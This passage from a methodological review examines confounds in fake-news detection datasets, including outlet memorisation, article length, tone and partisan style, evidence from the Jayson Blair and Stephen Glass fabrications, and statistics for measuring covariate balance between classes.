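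Testing on unseen topics lowers accuracy by about one point at most. However, the same outlets appear in training and testing, so a detector that has learned to recognise a website can still do so when the website covers a new subject. The small drop therefore shows that detectors can manage without topic when they can rely on the outlet, not that topic hardly matters.

Even the unseen-source results rely on few outlets, because splitting the 18 trusted sources into five parts leaves only three or four in each test. Przybyła also notes that converting web pages to text sometimes left in standard elements, such as invitations to share or comment. These help a detector recognise a particular site but are useless on a new one, which could explain some of the loss.

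Bozarth and Budak (2020), in *Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification*, tested five existing detectors on random splits, on articles from later dates and on outlets absent from training. They first deleted about 4,100 words and phrases that name news sites. On a NELA collection of 304,100 articles, the AUC of a detector based on counts of words and word pairs still fell from 0.97 on the random split to 0.72 on unseen outlets. Bozarth and Budak suggest that style conventions, such as the *New York Times*'s use of "Mr." before a president's name, remain after the newspaper's name is deleted.

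A detector that used only style and psychological features lost less. On a second dataset, about the 2016 US election, its AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.73 on unseen outlets but was 0.82 on later dates. On unseen outlets in the election data, one detector came second of five by AUC and fourth by F1, so the ranking also depended on the measure.

On unseen outlets, all five detectors also wrongly flagged articles from credible conservative outlets more often than articles from credible liberal ones, although for one detector the difference was no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests. One likely reason is that the training data contained few liberal fake-news sites, so a conservative slant was associated with the "fake" label. The detector with the best F1 (0.42) judged articles by which users had shared them, and its false-alarm rates for the two groups differed by 40 percentage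 points. The style detector had an F1 of 0.39 and a gap of 10 points.

### A larger test with many publishers

Verhoeven and colleagues repeated these comparisons on a much larger scale, in work first released in 2024 and since revised. They combined six years of NELA data, relabelled the publishers, deleted duplicates and masked the places where articles refer to their own publisher. The result has 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers. They report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which depends less than F1 on class proportions. With $TP$ and $TN$ for the correct decisions on the two classes and $FP$ and $FN$ for the wrong ones, it is

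$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. If the classes are equal in size and the detector is equally accurate on both, an accuracy of $a$ gives an MCC of $2a-1$, so an MCC of 0.46 corresponds to 73% accuracy.

| Kept out of training | MCC on familiar kinds of article | MCC on the kind kept out |
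|---|---|---|
| Least frequent publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Smallest topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Other years | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |

New topics reduced performance nearly as much as new publishers here, unlike in Przybyła's corpus. Masking and the number of publishers may have made outlets harder to recognise, so the detector had to rely more on subject matter. To test this, Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same model to identify an article's publisher. Its MCC was only 0.18, and it mostly recognised the largest publishers.

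This is less reassuring than it appears. Picking one publisher out of hundreds is harder than picking one of two labels, and a detector needs only enough information to choose the right label. Verhoeven and colleagues had also frozen most of the model's weights, which limits what it can learn. Zhou and colleagues' RoBERTa model easily memorised arbitrary labels for whole outlets.

When Verhoeven and colleagues trained on only the most prolific publisher in each of the rating site's categories, the performance gap between familiar and unseen publishers grew from 0.1 to about 0.5, even though hundreds of thousands of articles remained. This suggests that adding outlets helps more than adding articles. Detectors trained on a collection with a single source of real news, such as ISOT, will probably also do poorly on unseen publishers.

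Large language models that aren't trained on the dataset may still have learned about its outlets elsewhere. On a sample of 28,000 articles, DeepSeek's reasoning model reached an MCC of 0.52, against 0.41 for the trained detector. DeepSeek's written reasoning often referred to the reputations of publishers and of people quoted in the article. Verhoeven and colleagues warn that the model's score therefore probably overstates how well it would do on outlets it has no information about.

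### Length

In July 2026 Haroon reported that length is a confound in Ax-to-Grind, a collection of 10,083 Urdu news items. Its fake items average 117 words and its real ones 35. The builders took the real items from newspaper and television websites, where breaking news is often brief, and the fake ones from fact-checking sites and social media.

Haroon trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, on the Urdu collection Ax-to-Grind, and it scored an F1 of 0.929 on held-out items. Haroon then tested it on Notri-Fact, another Urdu collection, where real and fake articles both average 160 to 170 words. The model classified 13,350 of the 13,388 articles (99.7%) as fake, although only half were. Haroon's explanation is that the model had learned to treat long items as fake, and every article in Notri-Fact is long by the standards of Ax-to-Grind.

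The reported macro F1 for this test, 0.005, can't be right. A program that calls everything fake on a balanced set has an F1 of 0.67 on the fake class and zero on the real class, so its macro F1 is 0.33. The 0.005 must be the F1 of the real class alone. If about 17 of the 38 articles that the model called real were in fact real, we get both that figure and the reported accuracy of 50.1%. The F1 of the fake class is then 0.67 and the macro F1 about 0.34. Haroon coded real articles as 1, and scikit-learn, the library used in the study, returns the F1 of class 1 by default. The detector is still useless with the corrected score, but listing 0.005 beside the other scores wrongly suggests that it did far worse than guessing.

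Haroon also cut every Ax-to-Grind item to at most 50 words and retrained the model. F1 fell only from 0.929 to 0.922, and Haroon concludes that length had inflated the score only slightly. The test can't support that conclusion, because the classes still differ in length after the cut. A 117-word item now has 50 words while a 35-word item still has 35, so the model can still learn that items at the limit tend to be fake.

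Length remains the most plausible cause of the collapse, but the two collections differ in other ways too. Political terms dominate Ax-to-Grind, for example, while Notri-Fact has much more about cricket and films. Two further tests would help show whether length is responsible. Training a classifier on word count alone would show how much of the 0.929 it can reproduce. Shortening the Notri-Fact articles to 35 words would show whether the model trained on Ax-to-Grind then labels them real.

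Training on Notri-Fact and testing on Ax-to-Grind worked far better, with an F1 of 0.771. Haroon credits the equal lengths in Notri-Fact, which would have forced the model to use content. But the model scored 0.954 on Notri-Fact itself, 18 points higher, so balancing length can't have removed everything specific to that collection.

### What else changes with the outlets

On the NELA data, the score is almost 17 points lower on a source-disjoint split than on a random split. Memorised outlets may not explain all of that drop, because other things change when the outlets do.

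New outlets cover different subjects, and some subjects are harder to classify. Zhou and colleagues found that, on unseen outlets, the articles RoBERTa classified correctly were often about sport and those it got wrong were mostly about politics. A test set with more political outlets would give a lower score even if the detector had memorised nothing.

The signs of unreliable news may also differ by topic. Francis (2024), in *Variation between credible and non-credible news across topics*, compared 41,172 articles on five topics, with equal numbers of credible and non-credible articles in each. Credible articles were more narrative in style than non-credible ones in economic news, by 0.87 standard deviations, but less narrative in health news, by 0.41. A detector that learned the economic pattern would therefore be misled by health news, even without memorisation. But the corpus draws on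 only 13 outlets, so some of these differences may come from which outlet covered which topic.

Labelling whole sites also gives some articles the wrong label in NELA, as it does in ISOT. The *Daily Mail* has a low rating on Media Bias/Fact Check, so its accurate report that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen counts as unreliable. Zhou and colleagues found very similar reports from outlets with high ratings. A detector that has memorised the *Daily Mail*'s label therefore scores better on this article than one that judges it on its merits.

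This kind of noise can account for a large part of the loss. Suppose half of the test articles come from flagged sites, a share $q$ of those are actually unreliable, and all articles from the other sites are reliable. A classifier that judged every article correctly would match the labels on a share $(1+q)/2$ of the test set. If $q$ were 0.6, it would score 80%, about the same as RoBERTa on unseen outlets.

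The true value of $q$ for NELA is unknown, but it is well below 1. Verhoeven and colleagues read 157 articles from both reliable and unreliable kinds of publisher, and judged only 30 of them likely or almost certain to be non-credible.

Class proportions can also shift because outlets differ greatly in size. In Przybyła's corpus, 13 of the untrustworthy sites have more than 1,000 documents each and 77 have fewer than 50, so moving one large site from training to testing changes the class proportions in both sets. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by balancing the classes in every split. Without this balancing, F1 can fall for the same reasons as in ISOT's topic-disjoint split.

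The gap between the two splits can also understate the problem. Unseen outlets often share a confound with familiar ones, such as political slant, so the shortcut still works on them. Verhoeven and colleagues' detector lost 0.10 in MCC on unseen publishers, but 0.37 when it had seen no right-leaning publishers in training. A source-disjoint split with left- and right-leaning publishers in both the training and test sets would miss most of that larger loss.

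Changing the texts isolates a confound more directly than changing the split. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) used language models to inject a chosen sentiment, style or topic into the texts of 16 misinformation datasets. Detectors trained on the data generally became less accurate, though accuracy held steady or rose on some datasets where the classes already differed in such a property. The items and their labels stay the same, but the altered texts are partly machine-written, which may affect a detector in ways unrelated to the property being tested.

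## Do tone and writing style reveal fabrication once author and outlet are held fixed?

In Przybyła's tests and in Bozarth and Budak's, the detectors whose performance dropped least on unseen outlets included the ones that used style features instead of vocabulary. One possible reason is that people who make up news write differently from people who report it, whatever the outlet. Testing that idea requires fabricated and reported articles from the same kind of outlet, and preferably by the same author.

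### Early evidence for a fake-news style

Horne and Adalı (2017) argued in *This Just In* that fake news doesn't imitate real news closely. They collected 75 real, 75 fake and 75 satirical stories about US politics and measured dozens of properties of each. The fake stories were shorter than the real ones and used shorter words, fewer nouns, fewer quotations and more adverbs. Their headlines were longer and had more proper names and more words in capitals.

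A simple classifier using four of these properties (word count, number of nouns, number of quotations, and the ratio of distinct words to total words) distinguished fake articles from real ones with 71% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier using four properties of the headlines reached 78%. On 71 election stories that had spread widely on Facebook, Horne and Adalı got 77% for the articles (against a baseline of 57%) and 71% for the headlines (against 49%). They concluded that fake news articles state their claim in the headline and contain little argument in the body.

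But no outlet supplied both real and fake stories. The real ones came from ten large news organisations, such as the BBC and the *Wall Street Journal*, and the fake ones from eight websites, such as Infowars. The classifier may have learned the difference between a professional newsroom and a small website. One of its four features is length, which newsrooms set by convention.

The word "repetitive" in the paper's full title is also doubtful. Horne and Adalı measured repetition by the ratio of distinct words to total words, where a low ratio means more repetition. But they report a higher ratio for the fake stories in both datasets, so by this measure the fake stories were less repetitive than the real ones. The ratio also tends to rise as articles get shorter, because common words recur less, so it is partly another measure of length.

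### Partisan style and false content

*A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* (Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues, 2017) uses data that makes it possible to separate an outlet's style from the falsehood of its articles. BuzzFeed journalists had checked, claim by claim, everything nine political publishers posted on Facebook on seven weekdays in September 2016. Potthast and colleagues recovered 1,627 of the linked articles.

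| Publishers | Mostly true | Mixture of true and false | Mostly false | No factual content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three mainstream | 806 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| Three left-wing | 182 | 51 | 15 | 8 |
| Three right-wing | 276 | 153 | 72 | 44 |

The researchers counted the mostly false articles and those that mixed true and false content as fake, which makes 299 fakes. The six partisan publishers wrote 291 of them, or 97%. A program that called every partisan article fake and every mainstream article real would therefore have an AUC of 0.81 on the articles with factual content, although it couldn't tell a false article from a true one by the same publisher. If the researchers had taken their fakes from the partisan sites and their real articles from the mainstream ones, as many dataset builders do, the same program would have made no errors.

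Potthast and colleagues trained classifiers on style features such as short sequences of letters and parts of speech, readability scores, and the share of words in quotation marks. They tested only on publishers absent from the training data. Style separated partisan from mainstream articles with an F1 of 0.78. A classifier trained without left-wing articles still labelled 74% of them as partisan, so left-wing and right-wing partisan articles seem to share a style.

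They then dropped the mainstream publishers and tested whether the classifier could tell fake from real among the partisan articles only. F1 fell to 0.46, below the 0.56 from calling everything fake. Accuracy was 55%, while calling everything real would have given 61%. A style detector trained on the whole corpus could score well by recognising partisan writing, and it would wrongly flag many of the 458 partisan articles that the journalists had rated mostly true.

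This is strong evidence that partisanship can be mistaken for fabrication in a mixed corpus. It is weaker evidence that fabrication has no style of its own, because the labels record whether claims are true, not whether the writer invented them. Of the 299 fakes, 212 mix true and false claims, and a partisan writer could have repeated a false rumour in good faith.

### When only the tone changes

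Tone may be the most reasonable part of style for detectors to use, since fabricators often want to make readers angry or afraid. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth, 2026) measures how much detectors' verdicts depend on tone. The researchers used the two parts of FakeNewsNet, PolitiFact and GossipCop, with 90 and 1,584 test articles respectively, half of them fake. They had a language model change the articles' emotional tone, with instructions to leave the facts alone.

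In the first test, they made the real articles negative in tone and the fake ones positive, reversing the pattern reported in earlier work. RoBERTa's macro F1 fell from 81.33% to 59.82% on PolitiFact and from 74.05% to 57.96% on GossipCop. SheepDog, a detector trained to ignore publishers' styles, lost 11 points on PolitiFact and six on GossipCop. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, two small language models not trained on these datasets, lost only four to five points but had started much lower.

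Tahmasebi and colleagues then gave Llama a positive, a negative and a neutral version of every test article and counted how many verdicts changed. For GossipCop, their counts give the following results.

| Version of the article | Real articles called fake | Fake articles called fake |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 34% |
| Neutral | 20% | 25% |
| Positive | 51% | 55% |
| Negative | 54% | 64% |

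Switching from a neutral to an emotional version raised the share of articles that detectors called fake by about 30 points or more, for both real and fake articles. The difference between real and fake articles is at most 14 points in every row. Tahmasebi and colleagues conclude that detectors tend to read neutral articles as real and emotional ones as fake, whether the emotion is positive or negative. They suggest that this happens because reputable agencies try to sound neutral.

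Their evidence supports this conclusion for language models not trained on the data, but not for every detector. SheepDog classified 93% of the real GossipCop articles as fake when given their neutral versions. Changes of tone disrupted all the detectors, but a trained detector can err in the opposite direction, presumably because its errors depend on how tone correlated with the labels in its training data.

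The test also depends on the facts staying the same. An expert compared 30 altered articles with their originals and found no changed facts in the ten neutral ones, but changes in three of the ten negative ones, mostly in quotations. This probably explains little of the swing, since none of these detectors checks articles against outside sources, but it means that some articles labeled "real" in the negative set were no longer entirely accurate.

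A Llama model trained on neutral-toned versions of articles reached a macro F1 of 87.76% on neutral-toned PolitiFact articles, so something other than tone separates the classes there. It could be the articles' names and subjects rather than fabrication, since changing the tone leaves these in place and they also predicted the labels in FakeNewsNet.

Researchers have seen a similar problem in claim-verification systems. *Automatic Fake News Detection* (Kelk, Basseri and colleagues, 2022) started from an earlier finding that such systems did as well or better when given the evidence without the claim. If so, the systems must have been using some property of the evidence, such as its tone. Kelk and colleagues tried to remove such signals, for example by keeping only the nouns, verbs and adjectives, or by making the text less formal.

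On claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, keeping only those three kinds of word raised macro F1 from 0.295 to 0.340. Seeing the claim then raised the score by 0.046, whereas before it had made no difference. On claims from PolitiFact, the systems still did better without the claim after every such step. Kelk and colleagues say their results prove that the systems use manipulable features, but the scores are too low to prove this. With three possible labels, a program that guessed at random in the right proportions would get a macro F1 of about 0.33. Their best score on each site came from a system that added information about emotional words instead of removing it.

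### Jayson Blair's real and fabricated articles

The closest thing to a natural experiment is a journalist who wrote both real and fabricated articles for the same outlet. In *The Language of Fake News*, Grieve and Woodfield (2023) studied one such journalist, Jayson Blair, who resigned from the *New York Times* in 2003. He had invented scenes and quotations, copied from other newspapers, and claimed to be reporting from Texas or Maryland when he was in New York.

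Grieve and Woodfield chose a deliberate liar because they think people adapt their language to their purpose. On this theory, a reporter who means to deceive should write differently from one who means to inform. A reporter who passes on a falsehood in good faith still means to inform, so there is no reason for their style to differ from that of a reporter telling the truth. *Veracity and register in fake news analysis* objects to defining fake news by intent because outsiders often can't verify what a writer intended. Blair's case avoids this problem because the newspaper investigated him and he later admitted to lying.

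The newspaper examined the 73 articles that Blair had published since late October 2002 and found problems of this kind in 37. Grieve and Woodfield left out four articles with co-authors and five with fewer than 300 words, which gave them 36 fabricated and 28 real articles. They measured 49 grammatical features in each. To compare the two groups on a feature, they used Cliff's delta. It takes every possible pair of one fabricated and one real article, and subtracts the share of pairs in which the real article has the higher value from the share in which the fabricated one does:

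$$\delta=\frac{\#(x_{\text{fake}}>x_{\text{real}})-\#(x_{\text{fake}}<x_{\text{real}})}{mn},$$

where $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of articles in the two groups. Delta is zero when neither group tends to be higher, and it equals $2\,\mathrm{AUC}-1$ for a detector that uses the feature as its score.

Word length differed most, averaging 4.84 letters in the typical real article and 4.68 in the typical fabricated one ($\delta=-0.56$). Real articles also had more nouns, about 32 per hundred words compared with 30 ($\delta=-0.49$). Fabricated articles had more emphatic words ($\delta=0.41$), more present-tense verbs and more pronouns. Of the 49 features, 28 had a delta above 0.147 in absolute value, and differences below that are conventionally considered negligible.

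Grieve and Woodfield group these differences into two patterns. Blair's real articles were denser, with more information in each sentence, and they showed more conviction, for instance by predicting what would happen next. Grieve and Woodfield think the fabricated articles were less dense because he wrote them in a hurry and would have had to invent more to make them denser. They think these articles showed less conviction because he knew the stories were untrue.

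### How much of the difference is chance or topic

Grieve and Woodfield ran no significance tests. They reasoned that they had every article that met their criteria, and so had no larger population to generalise to. That is fair for a description of these 64 articles, but the claim that lying changed how Blair wrote goes further. Even if lying had no effect, the two groups would differ somewhat by accident. The typical size of such accidental differences is about

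$$\mathrm{SD}(\delta)\approx\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{3mn}},$$

which is 0.147 for groups of 28 and 36. By coincidence, this is the same as the limit for a negligible difference. Roughly a third of features would exceed it by chance, so one would expect about 16 of the 49 to count as different even if Blair had written all his articles in the same way.

The result is therefore less impressive than 28 features out of 49 sounds, but eight features have an absolute delta of at least 0.30, where chance would produce about two. These eight include word length, nouns, emphatic words and present-tense verbs.

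Topic is a bigger problem. Most of Blair's articles in this period were about a series of sniper attacks around Washington, and these included both real and fabricated ones. He also wrote 13 about soldiers and their families during the Iraq War, all fabricated. Stories about worried parents naturally have more pronouns and fewer abstract nouns than reports of court hearings. Grieve and Woodfield also found that 88% of the clauses beginning with "who" in Blair's real articles described experts and officials, compared with only 67% in his fabricated ones. They interpret this as a sign of reporting that is harder to check. But the other people these clauses describe in the fabricated articles include a "mother", "son" and "husband", which one would expect in stories about soldiers' families.

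Grieve and Woodfield repeated the comparison with only the sniper stories, 25 real and 20 fabricated. The eight strongest features all still differed, and the others kept the same direction. This is reassuring, but these stories make up most of the original set, so the result isn't independent confirmation. In total, 18 features exceeded the limit, and with groups this small, chance alone would produce about 20.

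Even within one topic, the real and fabricated articles may be of different kinds. The real sniper stories have headlines such as "Virginia Indicts Young Sniper Suspect on Murder Charges", while the fabricated ones include "Peace and Answers Eluding Victims of the Sniper Attacks". The second sounds like a long feature, and the fabricated articles were longer on average, at 980 words against 748. This difference in article type could explain what Grieve and Woodfield call the most distinctive pattern. Blair attributed statements with "says" only in his fabricated articles, and used "said" elsewhere. They suggest that the present tense subtly expresses doubt. But feature writers often use "says" to make a scene more vivid, and both of their examples come from stories about soldiers' families.

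Some difference in type between Blair's fabricated and genuine articles is unavoidable. He faked trips and interviews, so the articles he fabricated tended to be ones that called for them. A researcher who compared only articles of exactly the same type might have almost no fabricated ones left.

### Stephen Glass's magazine articles

Smith (2026), in *Lying in print*, applied the same design to Stephen Glass, who invented people and events in articles for *The New Republic* until the magazine discovered the fabrications in 1998. Smith's labels are cleaner than those for Blair. Of the 41 features that Glass published between 1995 and 1998, Smith kept only the 12 that outside evidence confirmed as substantially invented and the 11 it confirmed as genuine. Plagiarism alone didn't count as invention.

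Nouns made up 24.9% of the words in the fabricated articles and 26.8% in the verified ones. The fabricated articles had more verbs and more pronouns, especially "he", "she" and "they". They also had nearly twice the rate of downtoners (words that soften a claim) and about a third more negation, such as "no" and "not". Reading examples in context, Smith found that "just" expressed an attitude in 90% of its uses in the fabricated articles but 25% in the verified ones, where it more often had a plain meaning, as in "just before Thanksgiving". Smith alone did both the original coding and the check on it, so the agreement of over 90% between them doesn't show that another reader would have made the same judgments.

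The fabricated articles averaged about 3,430 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and the verified ones about 1,330. Smith reported frequencies per 10,000 tokens, which corrects only for the arithmetical effect of length. Glass wrote both a long narrative about taxi drivers and a short piece about milk subsidies, and these differ in style for reasons unrelated to honesty. The gap in length suggests that the kind of writing varied between the two groups, although Smith treats it as constant because all the articles appeared in the same magazine.

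The significance tests also overstate the evidence. They treat each of Smith's 55,786 tokens as a separate observation, although the tokens come from only 23 articles. The verified articles contain about 285 more nouns than they would at the fabricated articles' rate, or 26 more per article. Two or three articles full of references to regulations and agencies could produce most of that surplus. A test that used whole articles as its units, as Grieve and Woodfield did, would need a delta of nearly 0.5 to rule out chance with any confidence.

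### Whether the cues carry over to other writers

Blair and Glass worked for different publications and wrote different kinds of article, so a cue that appears in both cases is more believable than one that appears in either alone. Horne and Adalı's study, in which the real and fake stories came from different outlets, is also a useful comparison.

| Property of the fake articles | Horne and Adalı | Blair | Glass |
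|---|---|---|---|
| Length | shorter | longer | longer |
| Nouns | fewer | fewer | fewer |
| Pronouns | more | more | more |
| Adverbs | more | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Quotation marks | fewer | slightly more | not measured |
| Emphatic words | not measured | more | no clear difference |
| Negation | no clear difference | no clear difference | more |

Fake stories from small websites were shorter than real ones, but fake stories were longer when the same person had written both for the same outlet. The direction of the length difference in a mixed-outlet dataset therefore probably comes from differences between outlets. The difference in quotation also reverses when author and outlet are the same, though it is small in Blair's case.

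Nouns and pronouns are the only properties that agree across all three columns. Linguists associate frequent nouns with informational writing, and frequent pronouns and verbs with conversation and storytelling. Both reporters tended to invent stories about people, so this pattern may be a sign of narrative more than of lying. A detector that relied on it would tend to flag honest feature articles. Francis gives another reason for caution, because credible articles are more narrative than non-credible ones on some topics and less narrative on others.

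The two studies disagree about confidence. Grieve and Woodfield thought low conviction was a good candidate for a general sign of fabrication, because they expected writers to show less conviction when they know a story is false. But Smith concludes that Glass sounded more certain when he was inventing. In his fabricated articles, Glass used "most" and "just" in his own voice to strengthen or steer claims. In the verified articles, such language came mainly from the people he quoted.

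Jære's *Artificial intelligence makes fake news more credible* describes work by Silje Susanne Alvestad and other linguists in Norway on fake news in English, Norwegian and Russian. They compared Blair with other writers who produced both genuine and fake news, and found that the cues vary with the writer's reason for deceiving people. Blair, who wrote in his autobiography that he fabricated stories mainly for money, used few metaphors in his fake articles. Writers with ideological motives used more, often from sport and war. The group also found that writers of fake news often overuse expressions of certainty, such as "obviously", more so in Russian than in English. Alvestad concludes that there is no universal language of fake news.

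The variation between writers is well supported, but motive is a less certain explanation for it. The ideological writers published opinionated pieces on partisan websites, while Blair wrote news reports for a newspaper. Motive, outlet and type of article changed together, so this comparison has the same weakness as the benchmarks its authors criticise.

Same-author corpora are still the best evidence that fabrication can affect style, and if it does, matching real and fake articles on every stylistic property would remove some of what a detector should find. But the effect is small. Word length, the strongest cue in Blair's articles, would rank a fabricated article as more suspicious than a real one in about 78% of pairs. That figure is optimistic because word length was picked as the best of 49 features using the same articles. Word length might help an editor who already has dozens of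 verified articles by a suspected reporter. It is much less useful to a detector judging a single article by an unfamiliar writer, because two honest writers' average word lengths could easily differ by more than the 0.16 letters that separated Blair's real articles from his fabricated ones.

Few reporters have been caught fabricating on this scale, and even fewer have had their other work checked, so researchers who want hundreds of matched pairs have to commission invented articles or edit real ones. The resulting fakes weren't written by anyone trying to get a false story past an editor.

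## How can the balance between two classes of documents be measured?

Researchers who commission or edit fakes to resemble real articles need to check how well the two match. They first measure the covariates of every document, such as its topic, tone and length, and then compare the distributions of those measurements in the two classes. Mistakes in either step can make the classes look more or less alike than they are.

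### Turning documents into numbers

A topic model treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together. An article about a farm bill might be 70% agriculture and 30% Congress. The researcher chooses the number of topics, and that choice can hide an imbalance. In a model with only ten topics, vaccine stories and diet stories may both fall under health. If all the fake articles in a corpus were about vaccines and all the real ones about diets, the corpus would then look balanced. In a model with hundreds of topics, some may represent one outlet's standard phrases instead of a subject.

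An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a neural model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two articles on the same event can have similar embeddings even if they share few words. But embeddings also reflect tone and style, so a difference between two sets of embeddings doesn't show whether the subject, tone or style differs. Many embedding models also use only the first few hundred words of a text.

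Simple sentiment tools count words from lists of positive and negative terms, so a neutral report of a fatal crash gets a negative score for words like "killed" and "injured". Other tools are classifiers trained on texts that people have rated. These can make errors on kinds of text missing from their training data, and machine-written news may be one of those kinds.

A tool whose errors differ between the two classes is worse than one that makes the same errors on both. Suppose a sentiment tool scores machine-written articles 0.3 standard deviations too high, because the language model prefers mild words where a reporter would use blunt ones. If a researcher selects articles so that the tool's scores match, the machine-written articles will actually be 0.3 standard deviations more negative than the human ones. To rule this out, the researcher has to have people rate a sample from each class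 and compare the tool's errors on the two samples. In *LLM-Generated Negative News Headlines Dataset*, Babalola, Ojokoh and Boyinbode (2025) set out to test how well standard sentiment tools recognise the tone of machine-written headlines, but the paper gives no results for that test.

Stylometric counts, such as average sentence length, look more objective. They still depend on the program that splits the text, which may treat the full stop in "Mr. Smith" as the end of a sentence. Readability formulas combine several counts. The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the American school grade a reader needs:

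$$\text{grade}=0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}+11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}-15.59.$$

The readability grade is very sensitive on short texts. One extra syllable in an eight-word headline raises it by about 1.5. Babalola and colleagues used the language model Llama 3 to write negative headlines, whose grade averaged 12.78. Real headlines with at most eight words and punctuation marks in total averaged 9.8. The gap of three grades amounts to only about two syllables per headline.

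Some of those syllables may come from the prompt, which specified headlines without stopwords (short common words such as "of" and "the"). The syllable counter may also add error, because it estimated the count from word length when a word was missing from its pronunciation dictionary. Names are more likely than ordinary words to be missing, and the real headlines contained far more names.

### Comparing one covariate at a time

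The standardised mean difference (SMD) is the gap between the two class averages, divided by a typical standard deviation:

$$d=\frac{|\bar x_1-\bar x_0|}{\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_0^2)/2}}.$$

Here $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_0$ are the property's averages in the fake and real documents, and $s_1^2$ and $s_0^2$ are its variances. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether an article contains a quotation, the averages are the shares $p_1$ and $p_0$ of documents that have it, and the variances are $p_1(1-p_1)$ and $p_0(1-p_0)$. In ISOT, nearly all the real articles and almost none of the fake ones contain a Reuters tag, so the tag has an SMD of about 15.

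The SMD has no units, so researchers can compare the imbalance in word count with the imbalance in sentiment. Its expected value also doesn't grow with the size of the dataset. Medical researchers commonly treat a value below 0.1 as balanced, and the breast-cancer study *Electronic health record phenotype choice and real-world outcome estimates* set this threshold in advance. But Austin (2009), in *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups*, notes that there is no consensus on the threshold and that the acceptable difference probably depends on how important the covariate is. For a normally distributed covariate, an SMD of 0.1 means that only 7.7% of the two distributions' combined area doesn't overlap. A detector that used this covariate alone would have an AUC of 0.53.

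Equal averages don't guarantee equal distributions. Austin matched 2,430 heart patients who had been prescribed a statin with 2,430 who had not, and no covariate had an SMD above 0.03. But the variances of six of the 11 continuous covariates differed by more than chance would explain. The variance of blood sodium among treated patients, for example, was only 77% of the variance among untreated patients. Austin therefore recommends also reporting the ratio of the variances, which should be close to one.

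The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares whole distributions. Let $F_1(x)$ and $F_0(x)$ be the shares of fake and real documents with a value of at most $x$. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

$$D=\max_x|F_1(x)-F_0(x)|.$$

Suppose every real article has 500 words, while half the fakes have 200 and half have 800. Both classes average 500 words, so the SMD is zero. But half the fakes and none of the real articles have 200 words or fewer, so $D$ is 0.5. The best rule with a single cut-off on the covariate has a balanced accuracy of $(1+D)/2$, which is 75% in this example. A rule with two cut-offs would classify every article correctly, so even $D$ can understate what a detector could learn from one covariate.

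### Comparing topics and embeddings

Topic has no natural order, so an average or a cut-off makes little sense. Instead, researchers can compare the share of each class that belongs to each topic. Let $P_t$ and $Q_t$ be the shares of fake and real documents on topic $t$, and let $M_t$ be the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

$$\mathrm{JSD}=\frac12\sum_t P_t\log_2\frac{P_t}{M_t}+\frac12\sum_t Q_t\log_2\frac{Q_t}{M_t}.$$

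The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the topic shares of the two classes, measured in bits, is zero when the shares are the same and one when the classes have no topic in common. If the classes are equal in size, it equals the mutual information between topic and label, which was 0.28 bits in the invented benchmark of economics and politics articles.

The estimated divergence is too high in small samples, because a random sample rarely has exactly the same topic shares as the population. With 100 topics and 1,000 documents in each class, it averages about 0.036 bits even if both classes come from the same distribution. With only two topics, a divergence that large would require a 61% to 39% split in one class and the reverse in the other. A permutation test accounts for this bias. The researcher shuffles the labels many times, recalculates the divergence each time, and checks whether the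 value for the true labels is unusually high compared with the shuffled values.

For embeddings, the usual statistic is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a kernel $k(a,b)$, a function that is close to one when two embeddings are near each other and close to zero when they are far apart. With $X$ and $X'$ drawn from the fake documents and $Y$ and $Y'$ from the real ones,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=E[k(X,X')]+E[k(Y,Y')]-2E[k(X,Y)].$$

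The first two terms are the average similarity within each class, and the third is twice the average similarity across classes. If these averages are 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58, the result is 0.62 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.06. When the classes have the same distribution, documents are on average as similar to those in the other class as to those in their own, and the result is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, the result is zero only when the distributions are identical.

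The Gaussian kernel needs a distance scale, and *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) describes the common choice, the median distance between all pairs of documents. The value of 0.06 has no obvious meaning by itself, so researchers need a permutation test here too. Kernel tests can also lose power as the number of dimensions grows, a problem that *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) examines. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so a test on a small sample may miss a real difference.

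A large maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the embeddings of two classes isn't necessarily a sign of confounding. An embedding represents the whole text, so the MMD may reflect whatever distinguishes invented stories from reported ones, as well as differences in topic or house style.

### Using a probe as a test

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, propose a method whose result is easier to interpret. They train a classifier on some of the items to tell two samples apart, then measure its accuracy on the rest. If the samples come from the same distribution, the classifier gets about half the answers right.

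One experiment used papers from a machine-learning conference, sorted into categories. With 138 to 394 test examples, a small neural network detected the difference between each of five pairs of categories in every trial. A fast version of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) detected it in 24% to 97% of trials, depending on the pair. When both samples came from the same category, the network wrongly detected a difference in 0.2% of trials.

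A classifier that tests balance must be given only the covariates. If it is given the whole article, a high score could come from the intended signal instead of an imbalance in the covariates. Verma's classifier that used only the subject field tested balance this way.

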